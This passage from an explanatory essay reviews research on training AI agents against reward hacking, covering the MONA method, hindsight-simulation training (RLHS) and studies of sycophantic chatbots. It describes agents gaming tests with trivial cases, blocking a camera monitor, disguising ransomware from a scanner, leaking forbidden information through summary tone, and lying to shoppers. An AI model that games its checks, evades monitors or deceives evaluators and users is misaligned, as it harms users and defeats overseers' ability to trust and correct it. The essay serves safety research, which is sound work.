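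In the propaganda example, such an overseer could notice that the imagined passages are swaying it and correct for them. The agent would then lose its extra 0.2. Shah conceded that if the agent were stronger than the overseer, he would expect myopic training to do little better than ordinary training, if at all. Ngo said he too had mainly been considering an evaluator more intelligent than the agent, and that the answer would depend on how amplification works in practice. Debate has helped some judges and harmed others, so developers cannot assume they have an overseer of this kind.

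### Many separate judgments

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, replied that the agent's policy would be dangerous only if many approval judgments, each made more or less independently, added up to a dangerous policy. He compared an agent that maximizes a reward for "Turner has a fun day" with one that takes the actions he expects to lead to a fun adventure. He thought the first might take over the world to secure its reward, while the second would need his approval for every step of the takeover.

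Suppose a harmful plan has five steps and the evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each. If her mistakes are independent, she approves the whole plan once in 100,000 attempts. But if all five mistakes depend on a single false belief that she holds 10% of the time, she approves it once in ten.

Ngo answered that the judgments are not independent, because the evaluator always asks whether the action will lead to the outcome she wants. Turner objected that manipulating someone is different from seeking power. Ngo replied that an evaluator who wants a capable agent will approve of gaining power whenever she expects it to help. Turner later said that he had been thinking about how an agent reasons, while Ngo had been discussing how people train it.

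### Imitation

Evan Hubinger, whose survey of proposals for safe AI appeared the same year, thought agents trained to imitate were an exception. In the novel-writing example, the evaluator would write the next paragraph herself, perhaps with AI assistants, without looking at the agent's. Training would reward the agent for matching her paragraph. She never predicts what the agent's paragraph will lead to, so imagined propaganda can't raise its score. Propaganda in the agent's paragraph would lower the score unless she had written some herself.

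Ngo called this a reasonable point but did not expect imitation to compete with other methods. A theorem by Farquhar and colleagues assumes that an expert's approval correctly reflects how well things would go if the expert took over after the agent's next action. Under that assumption, a myopic agent that maximizes this approval does at least as well as the expert and may do better, while an agent that imitates the expert perfectly does only as well.

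The copied answers can also be wrong. Another participant said that random mistakes in separate answers do limited harm, unlike one mistaken conclusion about human values that spreads through the work of many assistants. Ngo also asked why an agent would aim to match the evaluator, since it might instead learn to pursue her goal directly and produce much the same paragraphs.

### Waiting for the outcome

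Shah suggested that the evaluator could watch everything the agent does and then give each action its own approval score. Ngo called this semi-myopia. Training still uses γ = 0, but the evaluator scores each action after seeing how things turned out. If an agent sends an email, she can wait for the reply before scoring it.

Semi-myopia makes the evaluator's job easier but brings back some of the incentive for longer plans. Suppose an agent sends a shop owner three progress reports that together convince her a failing project is succeeding. If she scored each report on arrival, the first two would earn 0.5 each. If she waits until she has read all three, she believes the project is a success and gives each report 0.9. The first two then earn credit for a false belief that took all three to create. An ordinary agent would pass that credit back from the last report itself, but here the owner's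 delayed scoring does it.

Shah replied that anyone worried about manipulation over N actions should give the scores before the agent has taken N actions. Ngo pointed out that the evaluator then loses the information that was supposed to make myopic agents competitive. Farquhar and colleagues later found in experiments that approval based on outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking.

### Manipulation within one episode

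The disputes over power-seeking and semi-myopia are mainly about longer plans. When one output can mislead the evaluator, a manipulative agent does not need a series of mistaken approvals, so Turner's reply does not rule out this kind of manipulation. Shah's point that small errors limit the damage from each choice still holds, but a small error can also make a dishonest output score higher than an honest one. An error of 0.2 was enough to do this for the propaganda novel.

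Ngo's example of the novel applies to a single episode, but under narrower conditions than his general conclusion suggests. The evaluator has to learn enough about the agent's plan to imagine the persuasive passages, and imagining them has to change her judgment. If both conditions hold, an agent can gain from passages it has not yet written. The two replies that address this directly are keeping the evaluator stronger than the agent, which corrects her error, and training the agent to imitate her, so that she doesn't rate its work at all.

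## Training on approval of predicted consequences

Ngo and Shah were arguing about hypothetical agents. In 2025, Farquhar, Shah and other researchers at Google DeepMind tested the idea in a few small experiments. Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The agent is myopic, and the foresight comes from the evaluator's predictions, which the researchers call foresight feedback.

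### Where the foresight comes from

MONA splits the score for an action into two parts. The immediate reward rᴵ is what the task pays at once. The approval rᴬ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In situation s, an ordinary agent picks the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards it can expect at later steps. A MONA agent picks the action that maximizes

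rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Training works like this:

1. The agent attempts the whole task, one step after another.
2. The evaluator estimates how useful each step will be, without using what actually came of it.
3. The training program cuts the attempt into single steps and adds the approval to each step's immediate reward.
4. It then updates the agent as if each step were a complete episode.

In the earlier crop example, selling the crop now earns 5 points, while tending it earns 3 now and 10 at the next step. Suppose the agent can also spend a step tampering with the market's scale, which earns nothing now but 50 points at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the totals are:

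| Action | Reward now | Discounted later reward | Ordinary agent's total | Evaluator's approval | MONA agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tend | 3 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Tamper with the scale | 0 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary agent tampers with the scale, while the MONA agent tends the crop. The evaluator doesn't have to recognize the tampering as a cheat, because she adds no points for an adjustment if she can't see how it would help. But if the agent convinces her that the adjustment will make the weighing fairer, and she adds 13 points for that, the MONA agent tampers too.

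Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that discovers it can make money by sending ransomware. If its developer penalizes it whenever a scanner finds malicious code, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA gives the agent no incentive to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't look more useful to the evaluator.

Scoring every step is not enough by itself. In the main comparisons, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same step-by-step scores, but ordinary training also reinforced early steps for later rewards.

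### Writing tests and then code

In one experiment, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved programming problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote a program, which earned up to 1 point for the share of the agent's own tests it passed and lost 0.002 points per character. The researchers wanted to imitate work that people can't fully evaluate without relying on the agent.

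Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left it room to improve. They trained it on 649 problems, ran each method ten times, and measured the programs' real quality with separate tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, so the agent's program passed them all by returning the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on the separate tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured score but wrote better programs, including one that sorted the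 list in the sorting problem.

Correct tests earned the same score whether they were narrow or varied. MONA therefore removed the reward for narrowing the tests without adding one for varying them, and any remaining variety presumably came from the model's existing habits. If narrow tests had been easier to get right, MONA would have favored them too. The team later said that in early versions of this experiment the model rarely tried to cheat, and both methods produced honest agents. In the final version, both agents tried cheating during training, but only the ordinary one learned to rely on it.

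An agent can also cheat in this task in a single step, by writing a program that recognizes each test input and returns the stored answer. MONA does not prevent this. Some agents did it, although the penalty for long programs ultimately outweighed the reward they gained.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never did it consistently, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

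### The camera gridworld

The researchers studied longer plans in a toy 4-by-4 grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in, so an agent that behaves as intended scores almost 1. An agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can get both boxes into the hole and score almost 2. The researchers wanted only one box in the hole, and their own measure of success deducted a point for the second.

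The researchers based approval on how valuable each position would be to an agent that behaved as intended. They then varied how many steps of real reward the agent could plan for before relying on this approval. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon lengthened, the agent became more likely to block the camera.

Next, the researchers added random errors to the approval, and the one-step agent did worse as the errors grew. A move in the wrong direction usually lowers the score by only about 0.02 points, for the wasted move and the move back, so even a small error can make it look like the best choice. Planning further ahead on real rewards helped, because the full point for getting a box into the hole outweighs many small errors. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the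 camera. But they could see which agents blocked it. A developer who can't see this would find it much harder to choose a horizon long enough for good work but too short for learning to block the camera.

The researchers also tried removing the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it avoided the cheat better than an agent with very noisy approval.

MONA can also undo a cheat that an agent has already learned. One set of runs started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with exact approval taught it to push in a single box. This took about as many training steps as learning the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes which behavior training rewards, and does not just keep the agent from discovering the cheat.

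### Six ways to form approval

The evaluator can base her approval on her own prediction or on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues rank six possibilities, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself after this step | The agent gets no credit for plans that only it could carry out |
| She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | She can still overrate a step she misunderstands |
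| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee cheating without telling her |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can nudge her into completing a cheat without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and she uses the result | The agent can use any cheat that works in the simulator |
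| The agent finishes the task in reality, and she calculates the scores that ordinary training would use | This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Their main experiments used the second kind.

An experiment on loan decisions supports the lower part of the ranking. The researchers calculated approval by having a fixed model finish the task and scoring the result. The agent learned to pass forbidden information to this model through the tone of its summaries, and multi-step reward hacking returned even though training still optimized each step separately. Farquhar and colleagues left tests of the full range in a realistic setting to future work, so the rest of the ranking depends on argument.

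The ranking applies only to cheats that take several steps. When the agent misleads the evaluator about a single step, showing her the consequences could correct her mistake, but it would also reward the agent for arranging consequences that look good.

### Trusting a stronger predictor

With a stronger predictor, MONA restricts the agent to plans that the predictor understands, and the evaluator has to trust the predictor to tell her what it knows. Traders in a prediction market have no reason to share what they know if they can profit just by betting that a cheat will succeed.

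The DeepMind team changed their advice about basing approval on predictions. When they announced MONA, they listed prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval. Three months later, they said that the evaluator must not simply rate whether she likes the outcome in a highly accurate forecast, because that would restore the incentive for multi-step cheating. They wanted approval to depend on consequences that a trusted person can imagine and understand.

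A reader suggested a different setup, in which a weaker, trusted model makes the decisions and a stronger model earns reward for giving advice that the weaker one approves of. A member of the DeepMind team answered that this amounts to MONA if nobody trains the weaker model. But if developers also train the weaker model on results, it will learn to follow whatever advice earns the most reward, and the stronger model will learn to give that advice, so the weaker model's judgment will no longer be a safeguard.

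### How long a step should be

An agent can still be rewarded for cheating within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the evaluator can judge accurately, and smaller by a safe margin than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. A step could be a long piece of work for a weak agent, but they expect the limit to be short and hard to determine for an agent far more capable than people. They think single steps are easier to judge because each one gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation and doesn't take the agent as far into unfamiliar situations.

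Very short steps cause a different problem, because they are hard to judge individually. An evaluator can say whether an email is a good idea, but she can hardly say whether the agent should type the word "however". When a critic asked how MONA would train an agent to use a computer, a team member advised against scoring every click and suggested that one step might contain a hundred such actions. He also recommended showing the evaluator the immediate result of each step, such as the page that a link opens. This relaxes the rule against using real consequences, but he thought it was safe, and it would prevent many simple mistakes.

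A compliment or an appeal to guilt takes only a sentence, so a developer who tried to prevent such manipulation by shortening the agent's steps would have to make them too short for anyone to judge.

### Flattery under MONA

Because MONA leaves sycophancy and all other single-step reward hacking in place, Farquhar and colleagues propose combining it with methods that improve the evaluator's judgment. They argue on practical grounds that MONA replaces a harder problem with an easier one, because a single misleading step is often easier to detect and less dangerous than a long scheme. However, the experiments on flattery and false answers show that people often miss a single misleading step.

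The team later called MONA and RLHF "pretty similar", because training a chatbot on ratings of single replies is already myopic. They said their paper is, in one sense, an argument that this common arrangement is safer than training on the results of long tasks. MONA can also optimize a real reward, such as whether a program runs, over a few steps before relying on approval. The similarity means that evidence about flattery from RLHF also applies to MONA. If raters prefer agreement when they rate replies, they may well prefer it when they predict how useful a reply will be.

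Explanations can make this worse. An evaluator who must predict the value of an unfamiliar step will want to know the reason for it, and Farquhar and colleagues let the agent give one before she scores the step. They acknowledge that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The score now depends on both the step and the explanation, so the agent can raise it by improving only the explanation. Cai and colleagues tested AI evaluators and found that ordinary explanations misled them in this way.

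In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes examines the same idea under its earlier name and concludes that it trains the AI to manipulate evaluators into giving high scores. He expects the AI's explanations to begin as helpful reasons for each step, become more elaborate, and turn into subtle manipulation, with outright disinformation where evaluators can't check a claim. He still agrees that the method avoids the narrower problem of training an AI to seek power little by little, and he thinks manipulation for a high score is much less bad than manipulation that helps an AI escape. That is reasonable as a comparison of catastrophes, but flattering and dangerous medical advice is just as harmful to a patient when the AI giving it has no long-term plan.

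MONA also doesn't determine what goals the agent develops. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers give a model a stable character, it may pursue cheats that its training never directly rewarded. Byrnes adds that an agent has to think about the future to predict its evaluator's approval, because the evaluator is thinking about the future too. The agent might come to value those future events for their own sake, and training would not correct this as long as it also helped the agent score well.

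### Lost performance

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because ordinary training maximizes that total. It will also miss good strategies that the evaluator can't understand. In theory the loss can be zero, since Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the true value of what follows under an optimal policy. But an evaluator who could give such approval would already know the value of every step, so the proof is little evidence of how well MONA would work with a real one.

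Byrnes expects the loss to be very large for advanced AI, perhaps so large that the AI could do nothing significant. One of his reasons is that the evaluator lacks context. Suppose an AI designing an airplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the evaluator can't tell without knowing much of the design. Even if she can confirm that the proposal is sensible, she also has to prefer it to a thousand or a million similar proposals that would achieve nothing, because the AI cares only about her score, not the airplane.

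Another reason concerns steps that gather information. In Byrnes's example, an AI working on laser sensors says it is unsure about a legal limit and proposes buying a safety standard for $225. The evaluator can't see whether it is really unsure, so she can only reward purchases that appear to clear up some confusion. The agent learns to propose those whether or not it already knows the answer. This is also deception, since the agent can earn approval by claiming a doubt it doesn't have.

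A critic of MONA raised a similar objection about simpler work, suggesting that an agent trained to use a computer would learn actions that impress its judges but accomplish nothing. A DeepMind team member replied that mistakes would usually correct themselves. If an inattentive evaluator approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, she can approve going back at the next step. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. Another team member added that winning approval dishonestly is easier for the result of a weeks-long project than for a single step.

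These replies are convincing for restaurant bookings, where anyone can see that the agent is on the wrong page, but less so for the airplane. The evaluator may have the full record of earlier steps, but reading it closely enough to judge the question about steel could take nearly as long as doing the work. Byrnes acknowledges that his estimate depends on how advanced AI will work, that it may not apply to systems built on language models, and that the method might carry no penalty with the models of the time.

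Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking by other means. One critic argued that the method would rarely be useful, because developers who can see the cheating can fix it directly, and those who can't have no reason to accept worse performance. A team member replied with the example of a coding agent that secretly leaves out error checks to make its programs faster, and whose developers attribute the later failures to bad luck. If they trained a second agent with MONA and found that its code failed less often, they would have a reason to switch even if they never noticed the missing checks. The critic found this plausible but still preferred to spend the effort on other safeguards, at least for the AI systems that will soon be doing safety research.

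Measurements could narrow this disagreement. The published experiments used tasks designed to reward cheating, so they can't show how much MONA reduces performance on ordinary work. Another reader asked for tests on tasks that weren't chosen to reward cheating. The team agreed that these would be valuable but said its core members had moved on to other projects.

### Learned approval and current practice

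Developers still typically reward long-running agents for the final outcome, according to *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method, which improved results on three benchmarks, gives each step its own credit but estimates that credit from how attempts turned out. Farquhar and colleagues don't count such scores as approval because they come from the real consequences of the agent's actions.

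The exact approval in the camera gridworld came from a calculation that no real evaluator could perform. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with less reliable kinds, including noisy approval, approval with built-in mistakes, and approval learned from examples. The learned version used two small models to predict the probability that a step belonged to the intended behavior and the probability that it belonged to the cheat. The approval was the first probability minus the second. Some versions also calibrated the predictions, adjusting them to match how often each behavior occurred.

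| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the DeepMind team released, and Heath did not repeat those runs. Those runs used about a million training steps, while the run with the best learned approval used 1,536. Most of Heath's settings had only one run. The agent with learned approval may have failed because the approval was poor or because its training was so short. An agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has little chance to cheat, and Heath accepts that this failure may explain the absence of cheating. Training agents with exact and learned approval for the same million steps would show whether learned approval can produce a competent agent, and whether that agent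 then learns to block the camera.

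## Letting the evaluator see consequences before scoring

MONA has the evaluator predict where an action will lead and keeps the real consequences out of the score. By contrast, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which simulates what a user does after talking to an AI assistant and how it turns out, and only then collects the rating.

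### Why predictions become too optimistic

The value of advice depends mostly on what happens when someone acts on it. A shopper who rates a chatbot right after it helps her choose a television hasn't received the television yet, so she rates what she expects, and her expectations come largely from the chatbot. Liang and colleagues argue that training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations too high. They call the result positive illusion, in which the chatbot invents or exaggerates good features and omits or plays down bad ones.

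They compare two ways of valuing a conversation. Let U(s) be the benefit the user can expect if the world is in state s, given how she will act after the conversation. The foresight value averages U(s) over her own beliefs b(s), and the hindsight value averages it over the beliefs w(s) of a simulator, called a world model:

foresight value = Σ b(s) U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) U(s)

The assistant's words can change b, but they can't change w if the simulator models the state of the world without using the conversation. The words still affect what the user chooses, as they should. The simulator simulates her buying the television she would choose after this conversation, then shows her what she bought.

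Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without one 0. If the chatbot tells the truth, she leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it claims that one television has 8K and she is 90% sure this is true, the foresight value of buying is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the lie scores higher than the truth. The hindsight value of buying is −1, so the truth scores higher when she evaluates the chatbot in hindsight.

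The simulator may be wrong too. If it assigns probability w to the television having 8K, the hindsight value of buying is 2w − 1, and the lie scores higher when w is above 50%. The chatbot can't raise w by being more persuasive. But over many conversations, training can favor lies that match the simulator's mistakes, just as it favors outputs that exploit the errors of a fixed reward model.

### Shopping, restaurants and courses

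Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise people choosing a product from an online shop, a restaurant or an online course. The adviser saw the features of three options, some marked as unspecified, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations provided better service. Each setting had 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

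The researchers measured true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase failed her requirement. If the purchase met her requirement, utility was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price she paid. For example, a customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1. DPO trains directly on the comparisons, while PPO uses a reward model fitted to them. With partial hindsight, the simulated customer learned only some facts about the outcome, such as whether the product met her requirement.

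| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Immediate feedback, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight simulated by Llama-2-7B itself, PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, since no other result is below 0. In one conversation, the assistant told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant trained with hindsight said none of the three televisions had it. The results were similar for restaurant and course advice.

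Hindsight training made the advice useful, though 0.18 is a modest improvement on buying nothing. The last row is encouraging because a developer may not have a simulator better than the assistant. However, a simulator in this shop does little more than check whether a listed feature matches a requirement, which is far easier than predicting the results of career advice.

### Tests with people and other benchmarks

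Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
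| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a company comparing those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. The purchases were imaginary, and each participant had one clear requirement that the researchers could check. Real shoppers often have vaguer requirements and wait days to find out whether a product meets them.

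The researchers also tested Llama-3-8B, trained only on shopping, on unrelated benchmarks.

| Test | Original model | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on TrustLLM's hallucination tasks | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| Accuracy at spotting invented answers in HaluEval | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Refusals to reveal private information | 62% | 58% | 71% |
| Change in answers when the user's preference changed (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

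Some of the honesty learned in the shopping task carried over to other tasks, but training on shopping alone only slightly reduced how often the model adapted its answers to the user's preference (last row).

### The objection from MONA's developers

Farquhar and colleagues treat RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, which MONA does not remove, but they still consider predicted approval safer for future superhuman systems. When the score depends on outcomes, an agent can raise its score by spending several steps arranging an outcome that looks good, as the agent did in their loan experiment.

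The RLHS experiments could not have revealed that problem, because each was a single consultation after which the customer acted and the assistant did nothing more. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with agents that carry out long tasks themselves.

Suppose a pipe leaks inside a wall, and the homeowner can monitor the leak only with a moisture sensor. She scores each of an agent's steps either by predicting its effects, as in MONA, or after watching the sensor's readings for a simulated month. The scores are illustrative.

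| The agent's step | Score from prediction | Score after the simulated month |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the pipe | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Paints the wall and says the paint will stop the leak | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Moves the sensor to a dry spot without giving a reason | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Moves the sensor and says this will help to dry the wall | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the evaluator scores actions by predicting their results, she rewards the lie about the paint because she believes it. Seeing a simulated month first would show her that the sensor still reads wet. But the simulation would make moving the sensor look like a success, because the reading a month later is dry. She wouldn't reward that action based on her own prediction, since she sees no use in it. Neither method catches an agent that moves the sensor and also has a convincing explanation.

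Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the simulator shows her. If it shows her the pipe instead of the sensor, moving the sensor fails with or without an explanation. An agent gains by controlling what she observes only if the simulator shows her those same observations. In the shop, the researchers could show customers the facts that mattered because they had written a complete list of features. Nobody has such a list for most long projects, and an agent can exploit whatever the simulator leaves out.

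### Using prediction and hindsight together

A developer could give each step the lower of its two scores. In the example, the repair still scores 0.7, the painted wall and the unexplained move drop to 0.1, and only the explained move still scores higher than the repair. But the rule also rejects good steps that the homeowner doesn't understand and good steps whose benefits arrive after the simulated month. Neither team tested such a rule.

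The evaluator could also use outcomes to improve her judgment without using them to score the current step. If she studied the results of many past repairs, she would learn that painting over a leak doesn't stop it, and she could then score new plans by predicting their results. The records would have to show what happened to the pipes. If they contained only sensor readings, she might conclude that moving the sensors fixes leaks.

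Developers could train a forecasting model in a similar way. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a model to predict events from the information available at the time and rewarding it once the outcomes are known. Such a model could advise the homeowner or improve the simulator. But it could forecast a dry reading without mentioning that the agent will get that reading by moving the sensor. MONA's developers found the same weakness in prediction markets.

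### Harms that arrive late

A simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much an evaluator can miss by looking only N steps ahead. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, and she discounts the future by γ, what she doesn't see can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

Here γ measures how much the user cares about her own future, so it can be high even when the agent is myopic. At γ = 0.9, the limit falls from 9 points with no hindsight to 3.1 with 10 steps of hindsight and 0.05 with 50. At γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 points with 50 steps. Short simulations are therefore adequate for a television but not for advice whose effects last for years.

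Some harms appear only over repeated conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with users improved their mood by 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided it. This benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and users' long-term well-being did not improve. One conversation had no measurable effect on emotional or social health, but repeated emotional conversations led to relatively worse emotional health. An evaluator shown even a perfect simulation of what follows one conversation would therefore see the better mood and almost none of the harm.

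A developer could catch such harm by scoring months of conversations together, but the agent would then have a reason to plan over months. She could reduce this problem by using the long-term evidence only to write rules for single replies, such as a rule that a companion should encourage users to see their friends.

The evidence is also hard to collect. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 people, only 37% of whom responded to a follow-up about a year later. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, add that researchers struggle to attribute changes in people's lives to particular model behaviors, and that the results usually arrive after developers have finished training the model. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. A specialist's rating in the first month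 would have reflected only the productivity gain.

### Users who never find out

Hindsight corrects a rating only if it reveals the deception. In one of the RLHS paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She bought the $950 model. If she later learns only that it has adjustable racks, she has no reason to lower her high rating of the assistant's false statement.

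Real users similarly give lower ratings to conversations whose harms they notice than to those whose harms they don't. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's suggestions against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and these users often said they regretted it. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users continued to believe them.

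This comparison supports the case for hindsight, but the method accounts for part of the result. The researchers could identify harmful actions mainly when users expressed regret, and users who express regret will naturally give low ratings. The data also can't show how the same users would have rated a better reply.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what happens when users can't see the result. Small Qwen3 models worked on tasks each day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model had judged successful from the user's reaction. In an online shop where the simulated users knew whether each purchase was right, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, compared with 63 for models trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22.

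In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the agent for changes it had made wrongly or not at all. Of the conversations chosen for training, 80% were failures. Over thirty days, the larger model's success on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%, but with training on the true outcomes it ended at 35%. The airline result is a clear reason not to treat a satisfied user as proof of success, but misleading thanks were not the only problem, because training on true outcomes also lowered the model's overall score, from 23% to 13%.

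Simulated hindsight has an advantage over real feedback here, because a developer can show the evaluator the database even if no customer would ever see it. This helps only if the evaluator knows that the database matters and the simulator gets its contents right.

### Asking users again later

Developers could also wait for real outcomes. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use the answers to test models, then to train them once researchers had validated the answers.

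Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest likes them. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply each time, yet weeks of such reassurance can delay an honest look at the situation. They suggest three signals, from cheapest to most expensive:

- A score for each reply based on behavior that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty.
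- A model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out.
- A direct comparison of whole conversations, preferring those that users regret less.

Users' answers to follow-up questions would be sparse, noisy and private, and a company could impose its own idea of a good life. One proposed response is to collect little data, ask permission, and let users overrule the assistant or opt out. These measures help protect users' choices but could bias the training signal, because people who agree to follow-ups may differ from those who don't.

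Letting people compare assistants would not replace later feedback. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then compared them without seeing what any of the advice led to. The sycophantic AI was the one that 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to. People were also more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

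Waiting longer can produce another misleading measure. Denton and colleagues point out that recommender systems moved from counting clicks to long-term measures, such as whether users kept returning. Those measures can still reward addiction. Regret is flawed in a different way, because a person who never discovers a better option won't regret their choice. If an agent's score depends on the user's regret a month later, the agent can improve its score by giving good advice or by keeping the user from finding out that its advice was bad.

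Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, because people don't do these things out of politeness. An agent can influence these actions too, for instance by telling a customer that returns are difficult. Developers can limit this by checking some cases against records the agent can't change. For a booking, they can look in the airline's database instead of asking the passenger.
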